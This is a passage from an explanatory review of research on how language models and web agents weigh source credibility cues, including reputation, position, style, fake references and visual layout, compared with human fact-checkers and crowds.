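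No one seems to have directly repeated the experiment on models from 2025 or 2026, but two newer studies test whether models act on their own assessments. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models, including GPT-5, questions with numerical answers. They then told the model that a news site gave a different number and measured how far its answer moved. In one version, the model first rated the site's reliability. The correlation between its rating and the size of the move was 0.46, where 1 would mean that it always moved further for sites it rated higher. This link is closer than the one Wan and colleagues found, but the model had just stated its rating, which may have encouraged it to act consistently.

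*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) uses invented scenarios in which two sources contradict each other. One source had been right in seven of its eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. The researchers asked each model which source had the better record and, in a separate request, which claim it supported. They then swapped the records and measured how far the model's choices shifted. In a further test, they changed the order of the reports.

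| Model | Identified the better record | Shift in choice when records were swapped (points) | Effect of order (points; positive favours the first report) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0% | 100.0 | −0.2 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0% | 88.3 | 1.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0% | 73.0 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | −2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 6.3 | −13.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | −8.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | −43.7 |
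| InternVL3.5-14B | 75.8% | 0.4 | 39.4 |

Qwen3.8-27B almost always identified the better source but never acted on that judgment, while GPT-6 Sol always did. The gap between assessing a source and relying on it therefore persists in some recent models but not in others. The scenarios explicitly include each source's track record, which web pages rarely do, so the results are weak evidence of how GPT-6 Sol would treat the two aspartame articles.

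### How far the set-up decided the result

Wan and colleagues withheld the pages' addresses. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), a study of named sources, describes their work as testing what evidence models find convincing, but not whose evidence.

The prompt told models to use only the information in the supplied text. This was a sensible way to keep their existing opinions about aspartame out of the answer, but it also discouraged them from using background knowledge that a careful reader would bring, such as why a sweetener association might play down a cancer risk. Instructions can change cue weights a great deal. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the relevant facts about the sources at the end of the input, the effect of swapping track records on Qwen3.5-27B rose from 1.0 to 25.6 points. It reached 64.4 points when they laid out the same facts as a ledger and added a rule for weighing evidence.

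The models also had to answer yes or no, whereas a chatbot that reads two conflicting articles about aspartame can explain that the studies disagree. For the open models, Wan and colleagues took whichever answer had the higher probability. If adding a sentence to the start of a passage that argued for "yes" raised the probability of that answer from 49 to 51 per cent, the passage went from a loss to a full win. A large change in win-rate may therefore come from many small changes in probability on questions where the model was close to undecided.

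Relevance is also sometimes the right cue to follow. One question in the collection asks whether coral snakes live in Africa. The "yes" passage explains that Old World species do, while the "no" passage describes where coral snakes live in the southern United States. The passages don't contradict each other, and a careful person would also choose the one about Africa. Even the Reuters passage, which counts as a "no", opens with the news that a World Health Organization agency would list aspartame as "possibly carcinogenic to humans".

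Wan and colleagues took their evidence about people from other studies, in which people rated websites or commented on their credibility. They did not show people the pairs of passages they gave the models and ask for a yes or a no. The tasks therefore differed, and the task seems to matter a great deal for models.

### When the model is the judge

Developers often use language models as judges to grade other models' answers or pick the better of two. These judges do respond to style. Chen and colleagues cite a finding by Minghao Wu and Alham Fikri Aji (2023) that judges may rate an answer with factual errors above one that is merely too short or ungrammatical.

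In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether fake references sway model judges. They took 150 pairs of answers, had a model invent a source for one answer in each pair, and counted how often the judge's verdict stayed the same. Judges sometimes change their verdict even when the answers are unchanged, so this count should be compared with how often the verdict stays the same when the judgement is simply repeated. The researchers measured that on the wider set of answers.

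| Judge | Verdicts that changed after a fake reference | Verdicts that changed on a plain repeat |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 33.8% | 9.4% |
| Qwen2-72B | 22.1% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o | 21.3% | 7.5% |
| GLM-4 | 20.4% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 15.4% | 14.4% |
| Claude 3.5 | 13.5% | 8.5% |

The fake references clearly affected ChatGPT but made almost no difference to GPT-4-Turbo. The percentages behind this comparison count changes in either direction, but in the cases Ye, Wang and colleagues examined closely, the judge explicitly favoured the answer with the citation. Invented books and quotations had more influence than invented web addresses.

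Emotional language had a larger effect. On mathematics and science questions, rewriting one answer in emotional language changed between 20 and 35 per cent of verdicts, compared with at most 3 per cent when the judgement was repeated with no changes. Judges generally marked emotional answers down, much as König and Jucks's readers marked down an aggressive speaker. However, some of the rewriting was odd enough to put off any reader. For example, a sample answer about which of two decimals is larger includes the comment that the result "ruthlessly reveals the cruelty of reality".

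These results may well differ from those of Wan and colleagues because the tasks differ. The question of which answer is better is partly about sourcing and tone, so a judge has reason to consider them. A model that must answer "yes" or "no" about aspartame only has to find what the passages state on that point, and a footnote may not help with that.

Chen and colleagues came close to testing this explanation by giving the same models the same passages with different instructions. They had GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2 paraphrase human-written passages without changing the facts. When told to rate the passages' quality from 1 to 5, both models preferred the machine-written versions. On questions from Google searches, for example, GPT-3.5 gave the human passages an average of 4.00 and the two sets of paraphrases 4.13 and 4.19. When told to rate how suitable each passage was for answering the question,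 GPT-3.5 no longer had a significant preference. LLaMA-2's preference shrank on one set of questions but grew on the other. When the models had to answer from a pair of passages, neither showed a consistent preference for its own writing.

The models also mostly favoured accuracy over authorship when they answered. Given a false passage they had generated and a true one written by a human, they followed the true one in 67 to 81 per cent of cases. This was partly because they could already answer some of the questions correctly, but on questions they had always got wrong without help, they still chose true passages over false ones in 57 to 75 per cent of cases.

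Chen and colleagues varied who had written a passage, not whether it had references. To confirm that the task explains the conflicting results on references, an experiment would have to add the same references to the same passages and have one model both judge the passages and use them to answer questions.

### Order and predictability

A document's position in the input can also affect a model's choice, although human readers seldom think of position as a reason for belief. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, GPT-3.5 relied on the first of two passages in 64 to 69 per cent of cases and LLaMA-2 in 54 to 61 per cent, and order mattered more than whether the model had written the passage itself. Among the model judges that Ye, Wang and colleagues tested, swapping two answers changed 43 per cent of ChatGPT's verdicts and 17 to 24 per cent of the others'. With three or four answers to compare,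 most judges kept the same verdict less than half the time.

Newer models differ in the direction of this bias as well as its size. The table of Zhang and colleagues' results shows that Qwen3.5-27B strongly favoured the later report and InternVL3.5-14B the earlier one, while order made almost no difference to GPT-6 Sol or Kimi-K2.6. An average can also hide a bias, since GPT-5.4's preference for the later report was 1.7 points when the disputed event happened early in the scenario and 26.0 points when it happened late. On the full set of scenarios, the order effect in Qwen3.5-27B fell from 41.8 to 16.0 points when the researchers added irrelevant material about as long as their other additions, and to 6.6 when they restated the facts.

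The other feature is perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is to a language model. It uses the same token probabilities as the training loss:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right).$$

Chen and colleagues used GPT-2, an older model, to measure the perplexity of their passages. The human writing on Google-search questions had a perplexity of 36.1, which means that GPT-2 was, on average, about as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 36 equally likely ones. GPT-3.5's paraphrases had a perplexity of 24.7 and LLaMA-2's 19.4. Language models usually write more predictable text than people do, so a preference for low perplexity would favor their text over human writing.

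Wan and colleagues found that LLaMA-2 slightly favoured low-perplexity passages, though the strength of the relation varied between models. This looks similar to the effect of processing fluency on people, but a text can be predictable because it is clear, because it is full of stock phrases or because the training data contained something similar, and a correlation doesn't show which of these is the cause. Chen and colleagues' paraphrases are a better test because they kept the facts constant. The paraphrases' lower perplexity was associated with higher quality ratings but gave them no general advantage when the models answered questions.

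### Pages seen as pictures

Models that work from screenshots can respond to the visual cues that Wan and colleagues left out. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?*, tested four such agents on saved pages from Amazon, eBay, Booking, Expedia and the American broadcaster NPR. They changed the appearance of one item on each page, such as a laptop, a hotel or a news article, without changing its text. They ran 50 trials of each variant and counted how often the agent clicked on the item.

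A coloured background raised the click rate by 11.7 percentage points on average. Larger items attracted more clicks, and items further down the page attracted fewer. On Booking, the agent UI-TARS clicked on the first hotel in 18 per cent of trials, but never clicked on that hotel when the researchers moved it to the middle of the list. People also attend most to what is large, colourful and near the top, so agents and people respond to much the same cues here.

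Typeface and text colour had no consistent effect across agents, though some individual differences were large. Comic Sans cut Qwen3-VL's click rate from 32 to 9 per cent, while several font changes made UI-TARS click more often. With 48 variants per item, some large differences will arise by chance. Blurring an item's picture usually made little difference, but blurring the whole item, including its text, sharply reduced clicks, which suggests that the agents still relied mainly on words.

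These experiments measured clicks, not belief. An agent that clicks on a brightly coloured news story has chosen what to read next, but it hasn't accepted the story's claims. Page design can therefore affect which evidence an agent sees, even if it doesn't affect how the agent weighs that evidence.

In *Visual Persuasion*, Cherep and colleagues (2026) gave nine models pairs of pictures and asked them which product to buy, which candidate to hire, or which house or hotel to pick. An image-editing model had first changed the lighting, background or framing of some pictures while keeping the object or person recognisably the same. The edits significantly shifted the models' choices, and they also shifted people's choices in online experiments with 154 participants. Making the surroundings in the two pictures more alike before the model chose reduced the effect but did not remove it.

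## The view that models have learned whom people trust

Wan and colleagues gave their models passages without web addresses, so the experiment couldn't show whether a model would trust Reuters over a stranger. On a rival view it would, because models have picked up people's opinions of sources from their training text. That text is full of such opinions. Journalists attribute figures to a statistics office, Wikipedia editors argue over which newspapers they may cite, and forum users dismiss a rumour because an anonymous account posted it. A model that learns to predict such text would have a second-hand form of what Tseng and Fogg called presumed and reputed credibility.

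If models have learned whom people trust, a model should favor claims from an invented registry office over claims from an invented social media user, because the type of source has a reputation even when the particular source has none. Its judgment of an article should change with the publisher's name, and the name should matter more when the article is about the publisher's own subject. Models from different companies should also largely agree, since they were trained on much of the same web text. Recent experiments support all of these predictions, with some exceptions.

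### Invented sources

For the main experiment in *Whose Facts Win?*, Jakob Schuster, Vagrant Gautam and Katja Markert used sources that could not have appeared in any model's training data. They tested 13 open models from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families. They created 7,440 pairs of conflicting records by changing one detail at a time about 373 fictional people, buildings, events and other entities. In one pair, a civil registry gives a woman's date of birth as 15 October 1986, while a second record gives 14 August 1987. Because the woman is fictional and both records are plain tables that agree on everything else, a model cannot use prior knowledge or writing style to choose between them. Without any sources, the models chose the altered detail between 48.7 and 53.6 per cent of the time, so the two versions were about equally plausible.

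The researchers invented sources of four types. They named newspapers by putting fictional place names into common patterns such as "The ... Herald", and named government agencies in a similar way. They made private individuals by combining common American first and last names, and social media usernames by combining two random words and four digits.

To measure a source preference, they looked at the probability the model assigned to each answer. Let $C$ be the two tables without sources, and $C'$ the same tables with source $x$ named on table A and source $y$ on table B. The source preference is

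$$\mathrm{SP} = P(A \mid C') - P(A \mid C),$$

averaged over all the conflicts, with each pair of tables shown in both orders. Suppose a model gives the 1986 date a probability of 55 per cent when neither table has a source, perhaps because it leans towards whichever table comes first. If the probability rises to 70 per cent once the registry's name is on that table and a username is on the other, the source preference is 15 percentage points. The subtraction removes whatever leaning the model had before it saw the names.

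Every model favoured a table with a source over one marked "No source available". When both tables had sources, each model's preferences formed an order with no cycles. The combined ranking put government agencies first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 models placed both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. Agreement between the models' rankings was 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. The combined ranking stayed the same when the researchers reworded the instructions, although with one wording only nine models placed both kinds of institution on top.

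Some steps in a consistent ranking can be small. For Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models, naming a government agency on one table and no source on the other shifted the answer by 29.6 points. When the rival table carried a social media username, the agency's advantage was only 3.4 points. The model's answers depended far more on whether a record had any source than on what kind of source it was. Repeating the less trusted source's table could also reverse the ranking.

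### Popularity, personal details and stated opinions

All 13 models favored popular sources. Schuster and colleagues gave popular newspapers a circulation of 25,000 to 600,000 and less popular ones 100 to 5,000. They gave popular social media users at least 1,000 followers and less popular ones fewer than 100. To test whether the models were simply favoring larger numbers, the researchers ran a control that replaced the word "circulation" with "Article ID". The preference disappeared, which suggests that the models were responding to popularity itself. Favoring popular sources resembles the endorsement shortcut that people use.

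Personal details mattered much less. Most models slightly favoured women, older people and people with academic titles. Studies of people also find that an academic title adds credibility, but they tend to find that people rate men as more credible than women, so the models did not copy the human pattern on gender. This may be because developers train their models to avoid sexist judgements, though the experiment didn't test this. Most models also slightly favoured a local newspaper over one from elsewhere, much as Americans tell pollsters that they trust local news more than national news.

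The researchers then asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible, without giving them any records to choose between. They tested 13 models on 15 contrasts between sources, for a total of 195 cases. In 139 cases, the stated preference matched the direction of the model's actual choices and was significantly stronger. In 38, the model significantly preferred one source when asked but the other when it answered questions. For example, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B chose younger people's records but named older people as more credible. The models also agreed with one another more in their stated preferences (0.77) than in their actual choices (0.59). A direct question may elicit the conventional opinion of a source, which is only part of what affects a model's answers.

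Nothing in the tables shows which date is right, so a careful reader might refuse to choose. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", most models hardly used it. Qwen2.5-32B used it most, giving it an average probability of 59.4 per cent when the tables had no sources and 45.8 per cent when they did. With the option available, 11 of the 13 models still ranked the sources as they had before.

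All these results come from models that had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning, about facts they didn't know. The names probably have their greatest influence under these conditions. Real pages give a model other evidence to use, and real publishers have reputations of their own.

### Famous names on identical text

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-4.1 Mini and Phi-4, on pairs of news stories or research papers that meant the same thing but carried the names of different real publishers. The researchers asked the models which item in each pair was better, which for news meant having higher journalistic standards. Since the content was equivalent and the researchers balanced the order within pairs, any consistent preference had to come from the name.

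Larger models had stronger preferences than smaller ones, and models with strong preferences ranked the publishers in much the same order. The preferences also depended on the subject. Models chose a paper from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96 per cent of the time when the topic was health, but only 19 per cent when it was computer vision. In a similar test of online shops, they chose Best Buy 97 per cent of the time for electronics and 51 per cent for groceries. This looks more like the judgement that Hovland and Weiss's students made when they trusted Oppenheimer on submarines than like a general liking for famous names, which wouldn't vary this way by subject.

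The models' knowledge of reputations had gaps. For papers on computational linguistics, they ranked *Symmetry*, a physics and mathematics journal, above a specialist conference on machine translation. GPT-4.1 Nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80 per cent of the time when it was identified by its full name, but only 53 per cent when it was identified by its handle on the social network X. An impostor might also gain a model's trust by adopting a handle that resembles a trusted name.

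Khan and colleagues also replaced the names with credentials. The models consistently favoured journals with a higher h5-index, a measure of how often other researchers cite a journal's recent papers. They were much less consistent about follower counts and the age of a source. Some favoured sources with fewer followers, and many responded differently to "established in" a certain year than to the equivalent number of years in existence. The models may associate the two phrasings with different kinds of publication, even though both give the same age.

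For a more realistic test, the researchers used 3,855 news events from AllSides, a site that shows how left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets cover the same story. Models had to choose one of three articles, shown with the outlets' real names, with swapped names or with no names. Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and they still chose those outlets' names when the researchers attached them to articles from right-leaning outlets. Part of the apparent preference for left-leaning articles is therefore a preference for particular publishers. Most smaller models chose about equally among the outlets. Telling models not to favour any source had little effect and sometimes strengthened the preference for left-leaning and centrist articles.

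Khan and colleagues counted how often news outlets appeared together with the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten collections of training text, and found that the counts did not explain how models ranked the outlets. Fox News had high counts and a low rank, while CNN and the BBC had lower counts and high ranks. One might expect the counts to match the rankings if models learn reputations from text, but people also use the phrase when they accuse an outlet of lacking such standards, so a high count can reflect either a good reputation or a bad one.

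### Agents that do their own searching

Identical articles rarely appear under different names outside a laboratory, and on a real search page one site's items may be better than another's. Song, Park and colleagues (2026) tried to account for such differences in quality in *Source Preference in the Wild*, a study of 12 search agents, which are models that write their own search queries and choose among the results. The agents ranged from the small Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, and handled 4,822 requests for products, hotels and academic papers. Each search returned up to ten results with a title, a short extract and a web address, and the agents could not open the pages.

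Song and colleagues treated two results from different sites as equal in merit if they met exactly the same user requirements. They had another language model check which requirements each result met, after removing site names and addresses so that these could not influence it. The model's judgments agreed with those of human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another.

Agents also favour certain positions in a list, so the researchers tested every rotation of each list. A list of ten results needs ten runs, with each result appearing once in every position. This let them compare a Booking.com hotel in third place with a matched Expedia hotel in third place from a different run.

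Each comparison counts as a win for a site if the agent selected its item and not the other, a loss in the opposite case, and otherwise a tie. Song and colleagues fed these results into a Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that rates competitors from pairwise contests and allows for the strength of their opponents. It gives each site $s$ a rating $\beta_s$, with the average at zero. The site's preference score is

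$$\tau_s = \frac{e^{\beta_s} - 1}{e^{\beta_s} + 1 + \nu e^{\beta_s/2}},$$

where $\nu$ reflects how common ties are. The three terms in the denominator stand for a win, a loss and a tie against an average site, so the formula gives the chance of a win minus the chance of a loss. A score of 0.10 means that the agent should select the site's items 10 percentage points more often than those of an average site.

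The researchers looked first at the four most common sites in each of the three areas, which gives 144 combinations of site and model. In 110 of them, the model significantly preferred or avoided the site. The median score was +15 points for preferred sites and −18 for avoided ones. All 12 models preferred Walmart, but only two preferred Target, another general retailer. Ten models preferred Booking.com, and six avoided Expedia. For ten of the 12 sites, no model preferred the site while another avoided it. Within the Qwen and Llama families, newer models had stronger preferences.

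These preferences could outweigh the user's wishes. Song and colleagues compared pairs of items that met the same requirements, except that one item met an extra one, and counted only the comparisons in which the agent selected just one of the two. When the weaker item came from a preferred site and the better one from an avoided site, the agent chose the weaker item a median of 68 per cent of the time. It did so 2 per cent of the time when the sites were reversed, and 19 per cent when both sites were neutral.

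### Whether the name is evidence

One defence of the agents is that a site's name carries real information about quality. A shopper who knows that one retailer has low prices and honest descriptions has good reason to favour it when two listings look alike. The matching covers only requirements that the user stated and that appeared in the extract, so one listing may still be better in other ways. Because the figures of 68 and 2 per cent come from real listings, they can't rule out such differences. Song and colleagues' results also give this defence some support, because sites whose items met more requirements tended to have higher preference scores.

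When the researchers removed site names and addresses from the results, the preferences weakened but did not disappear. Restoring them raised the scores of preferred sites by an average of 5.8 points and lowered those of avoided sites by 5.9. Most of this change came from the address alone. The preference that remained without names and addresses must have come from something else in the listings, such as the amount of detail in the extract.

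In a stricter test, Song and colleagues matched items from a preferred site with items from an avoided site. They showed agents each pair with the true sources and with the sources swapped, in both orders, so every title and extract appeared equally often under each name. If agents had chosen only by content and position, the names would have made no difference on average. The table shows how much an item's selection rate rose when it carried the preferred name instead of the avoided one.

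| Type of request | Smallest effect among the 12 models (points) | Median (points) | Largest effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 19.2 | 40.0 | 64.7 |
| Hotels | 2.5 | 11.5 | 24.1 |
| Academic papers | 8.8 | 13.8 | 21.4 |

Three of the hotel effects were too uncertain to distinguish from zero, but the effects for shopping and papers were clear in every model. The name itself therefore changes what agents choose. This doesn't fully refute the defence, because an agent that sensibly treats a retailer's name as evidence of low prices will also be misled when an experimenter attaches the wrong name. The swap measures the cue's weight but not its validity.

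When a user had set a price limit and an extract gave no price, agents sometimes justified choosing a preferred retailer by saying it usually has low prices. Song and colleagues then added the same acceptable price to both listings. Tulu-3-8B's rate of choosing the preferred retailer fell by 28.3 points from 87.6 per cent, about what one would expect if it had mostly been using the name to guess the price. But Qwen3.5-27B's rate fell by only 2.8 points from 96.4 per cent, so a guess about price explains little of that model's preference.

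Instructions also had uneven effects. Telling the agents that a site's address had no relation to the price changed their choices by at most 1.3 points, but telling them that the avoided retailer was usually cheap reduced the preference by 7.4 to 22.5 points. Similarly, Khan and colleagues' request not to favour any news source had little effect, but telling GPT-4.1 Nano to put price first when choosing among Amazon sellers raised how often it chose the cheapest from 48.4 to 70 per cent. Models seem to respond better to a reason for choosing differently than to a request to disregard what they have learned. Further training can also create or remove a source preference.

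### How models rate news outlets

Whether a preference among news outlets is deserved depends on how accurate the outlets are. *Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) compared the judgments of Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 405B with those of professional raters. Each model received the homepage text of 2,302 news sites and judged whether each site was reliable. The main comparison was with ratings from NewsGuard, a company that scores news sites on their editorial practices and transparency.

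The models flagged between 85 and 97 per cent of the sites that NewsGuard rates unreliable. They had more trouble recognising reliable sites, and GPT-4o mini called 33 per cent of those NewsGuard rates reliable unreliable. Much of the models' agreement with the rating services comes from easy cases. The models agreed with more than 90 per cent of the high and low credibility ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, another rating service. Of the sites it rates medium, GPT-4o mini called 75 per cent unreliable and Llama 66 per cent, while Gemini split them almost evenly.

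All three models were also much more likely to misjudge a reliable site as unreliable if it leaned right. This fits the AllSides experiment, in which models avoided right-leaning outlets' names, and suggests that models may have learned some people's views of whom to trust better than other people's. A corpus written largely by people who distrust conservative media would produce this result, but the way developers train a model afterwards might also produce it.

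Loru and colleagues asked the models for keywords to explain their verdicts. The models gave terms such as "neutral tone" and "transparency" for reliable sites, and "sensationalism" and "conspiracy" for unreliable ones. Wan and colleagues found that these qualities of style had little effect on models' answers. But the keywords may not reflect what determined the verdicts, and rating a page is a different task from answering a question. The models also read the homepages, so the study can't show how they would have rated an outlet from its name alone.

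### Experts, friends and other models

Some labels describe a kind of source without naming a particular one. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) asked four models yes-or-no questions and told them that a group of experts, friends or other language models had all given a certain answer. The researchers made that answer correct half the time, whatever the label, so it didn't help identify the correct one. The table shows how often the models gave the wrong answer when a group of nine had supposedly given it.

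| Type of question | Nine experts wrong | Nine other models wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| Moral judgement | 63.9% | 38.7% |

Without any such hint, the models answered 88 to 96 per cent of the first two kinds of question correctly. Friends influenced them about as much as other models did. For Llama 3.3 70B, Bajaj and Tiganj could also measure the shift in probability on the reading questions. Nine mistaken experts raised the log-odds of their answer by an average of 7.97, which multiplies the odds by about 2,900 ($e^{7.97}$). Nine other models multiplied the odds by about 40, and nine friends by about 10.

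In a second experiment, the tested models saw opposite answers from a person, either an expert or a friend, and a language model. They seldom changed the answer they had given without any hint. When they did, they switched to the expert's answer in 81 to 95 per cent of cases, depending on the type of question, but to the friend's answer in only 28 to 40 per cent. They favoured people described as experts, but not humans in general.

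Even the preference for human experts depends on the test. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) asked eight models from 2024 to rate their trust in an expert and in an algorithm on 27 tasks, from piloting a plane to recommending music. On a scale from 1 to 100, the models rated the expert 5 to 31 points higher on average. The models then received ten predictions from each, with the outcomes, and had to bet on either the expert or the algorithm. One had a 90 per cent success rate and the other 50 per cent. Most models tended to bet on the algorithm even when the expert had the better record.

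Bo and colleagues repeated both tests in January 2026 with newer models from the GPT-5, Llama 4 and Claude 4.5 generations. The average gap in stated trust had almost vanished, and the models more often rated the algorithm higher. They were also better at betting on the predictor with the stronger record, though they still leaned slightly towards algorithms. Newer models may therefore give less weight to a bare label when they are also shown a record of performance, as GPT-6 Sol did in Zhang and colleagues' scenarios.

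In one study, labels saying who wrote a comment swayed people more than models. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, asked 505 Americans to rate the logic of comments on news stories from 1 to 5. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as the argument that a practice must be right because it is traditional. Each participant saw all the comments attributed to a human, an AI or a mixture of the two, or saw them with no label. Fallacious comments averaged 3.35 with the label "written by human", 2.53 with the AI label and 2.40 with no label. The label made little difference to ratings of sound comments. When GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the same comments, their scores did not differ significantly between any two labels.

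This is a problem for the idea that models simply reproduce human trust. A partial explanation may be that "written by human" claims no expertise, and that anyone can assess a comment's logic without knowing who wrote it. A name would then matter to a model mainly when the text leaves something open, such as an invented date of birth or a missing price. This explanation can only be partial because mistaken experts still swayed the models on Bajaj and Tiganj's reading questions, even though the questions came with a passage containing the answer.

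### How much the findings conflict

Most of these results are compatible with those of Wan and colleagues because the experiments on names varied only the source, while Wan and colleagues varied the text. Adding a footnote might not change a model's answer even if naming a government agency as the source does. Wan and colleagues listed information such as the source's address as a subject for future work.

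The newer experiments do rule out the broader conclusion that models ignore the cues people use, because models respond strongly to reputation, which is one of the most important of those cues. But none of the experiments on names tested whether references or a neutral tone make a claim more convincing, so the earlier finding on style still holds for the models and task that Wan and colleagues studied.

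Models can also use both relevance and reputation. When the sites were neutral, Song and colleagues' agents chose the item that met more requirements in about four cases out of five. A preferred name could reverse that choice, but the agents were deciding what to buy, not what was true. To test directly how the two cues affect judgments about truth, researchers could restore the addresses to Wan and colleagues' pages, add the sentence repeating the question to some of them, and check whether a closer match could make a model favor an obscure blog over Reuters. They would also have to drop the instruction to use only the information in the text.

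The two lines of research seem to conflict over unknown individuals. Adding an invented author's name and phone number to a passage did not help it in Wan and colleagues' experiment, yet Schuster and colleagues' models favoured a record from an invented person over one without a source. The wording probably explains much of this difference. Schuster and colleagues marked the rival record "No source available", which draws attention to the lack of a source. In a further test, they left out that phrase, along with all mention of sources in the instructions. Almost all the models still favoured institutions, though less strongly, but a private individual's name helped with only some models.

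## The dispute over whether models should copy human judgement

Models use some of the same cues as people, such as a publisher's reputation, but make little use of others, such as references. Whether developers should close that gap depends on how good the human cues are. Wan and colleagues regard the gap as a fault. If a sentence that merely repeats the question can persuade a model, anyone selling something can add one to their text. They suggest that developers may need to train models to agree better with human judgements, but admit that the solution isn't clear-cut.

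Another answer is that models should defer to institutions with good track records. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster and colleagues hold that trust in institutions is generally good, but that no single ranking of sources suits every context. On this view, a model that ranks a civil registry above an anonymous account is behaving roughly as it should, even if it ignores tone. A developer could go further and let the model retrieve only from a list of trusted sources.

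People who study how to combine evidence tend to judge a source less by its appearance or reputation than by how often it is right and whether its report is independent of the others. Newsrooms apply part of this standard when they require two sources for a story. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) points out that this rule counts independent sources, so ten newspapers printing the same agency report count as one. Applied strictly, the standard means that a model should ignore both appearance and reputation wherever it can check accuracy and independence itself.

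### Fact-checkers, historians and students

In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched ten professional fact-checkers, ten historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates judge live websites. Participants described their thoughts aloud and could click links, open new tabs and search as they normally would.

In one task, people compared articles about bullying from two American medical organisations. The American Academy of Pediatrics has 64,000 members and publishes the field's leading journal. The American College of Pediatricians is a splinter group of perhaps 200 to 500 members that broke away in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. Its article had an official-looking logo, an address ending in .org, an abstract, a doctor's name and a list of references. In another task, people evaluated minimumwage.com, a project of the Employment Policies Institute. The institute calls itself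 a non-profit research organisation, but a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels created it.

| Measure | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of conclusion about the College (0 to 2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Quality of conclusion about the Academy (0 to 2) | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Average time before leaving the College's page, for those who left | 32 s | 88 s | 100 s |
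| Quality of conclusion about minimumwage.com (0 to 4) | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.52 |
| Traced minimumwage.com to the firm | 100% | 60% | 40% |

Every fact-checker judged the Academy the more reliable source on bullying. Half the historians wouldn't choose, and 60 per cent of the students chose the College. The fact-checkers did better because they read laterally, which means leaving an unfamiliar site almost at once and opening new tabs to see what others say about it. One spent eight seconds on the College's page, searched for the organisation's name, read its Wikipedia entry and came back to the article more than a minute later. Most historians and students stayed on the site and judged it by what they saw there. Seven historians commented on the references, although these included an online dictionary and two Yahoo News blogs.

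Wineburg and McGrew's study is strong evidence against trusting a site's appearance when its owner has a motive to make it look credible. It is weaker evidence about the web as a whole, because they chose sites whose appearance was misleading. They also scored participants on how well those participants understood who was behind a site, not on whether they could tell which of its claims were true.

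Relevance misled people too. One student preferred the College's article because "this just provides more information relevant to the topic", much as Wan and colleagues' models preferred passages that matched the question. So a developer who wants a model to copy human judgement has to decide which humans it should copy. The fact-checkers are the obvious choice, but they used reputation too. They ignored a site's description of itself and relied on Wikipedia, newspapers and a watchdog site, using what Tseng and Fogg called reputed credibility.

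Other people can learn lateral reading. According to the education website Edutopia, students who took six lessons in it improved their scores by 71 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for students in ordinary government classes. A model with a search tool could also read laterally, but one that is given two extracted passages and told to use nothing else can't. Searching also takes some skill. When one historian tried to investigate minimumwage.com, her badly worded query returned a page of results from the organisation she was investigating. Ashkinaze and colleagues cite research showing that searching online can increase belief in false claims.

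### What a crowd knows about news sources

Individuals may judge news sources poorly even when the average of their ratings is good. Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2019) ran two experiments, with 1,010 and 970 Americans, who rated their familiarity with and trust in 60 news sources. These included mainstream outlets, hyperpartisan sites and sites that published blatantly false stories. When Democrats' and Republicans' ratings were weighted equally, every mainstream source but one scored higher for trust than every hyperpartisan or fake one.

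These politically balanced ratings correlated at 0.90 with those of professional fact-checkers. Nieman Lab (2019), which covers journalism research, quotes this as "remarkably high agreement". Much of that agreement must come from the wide gap between mainstream and fake news, so it doesn't show that a crowd could rank two respectable newspapers.

When Pennycook and Rand excluded ratings from people who didn't know a source, the crowd's ratings became much less accurate. Unfamiliarity was apparently a useful warning sign, because few people have heard of most fake sites. Reputation is therefore a fairly valid cue for news, but relying on it penalises honest outlets that are new or small.

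The standard here was fact-checkers' opinions of each outlet, not a count of errors in its stories. Ashkinaze and colleagues note that different organisations' ratings of news sites broadly agree. This suggests that the ratings reflect real differences between the sites, though raters with the same assumptions would also agree. They add that a site's reliability may depend on the claim; Drugs.com, for example, is more credible on medicines than on films.

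### Why a cue that is cheap to fake loses value

Joseph Walther and Malcolm Parks proposed warranting theory in 2002 to explain how people judge what strangers online say about themselves. People give more weight to information that the person it describes could not easily have manipulated. A newspaper article about someone therefore has more warranting value than the person's own profile. Walther and Parks also described partial warrants, details that people supply themselves but others can check, such as a full name.

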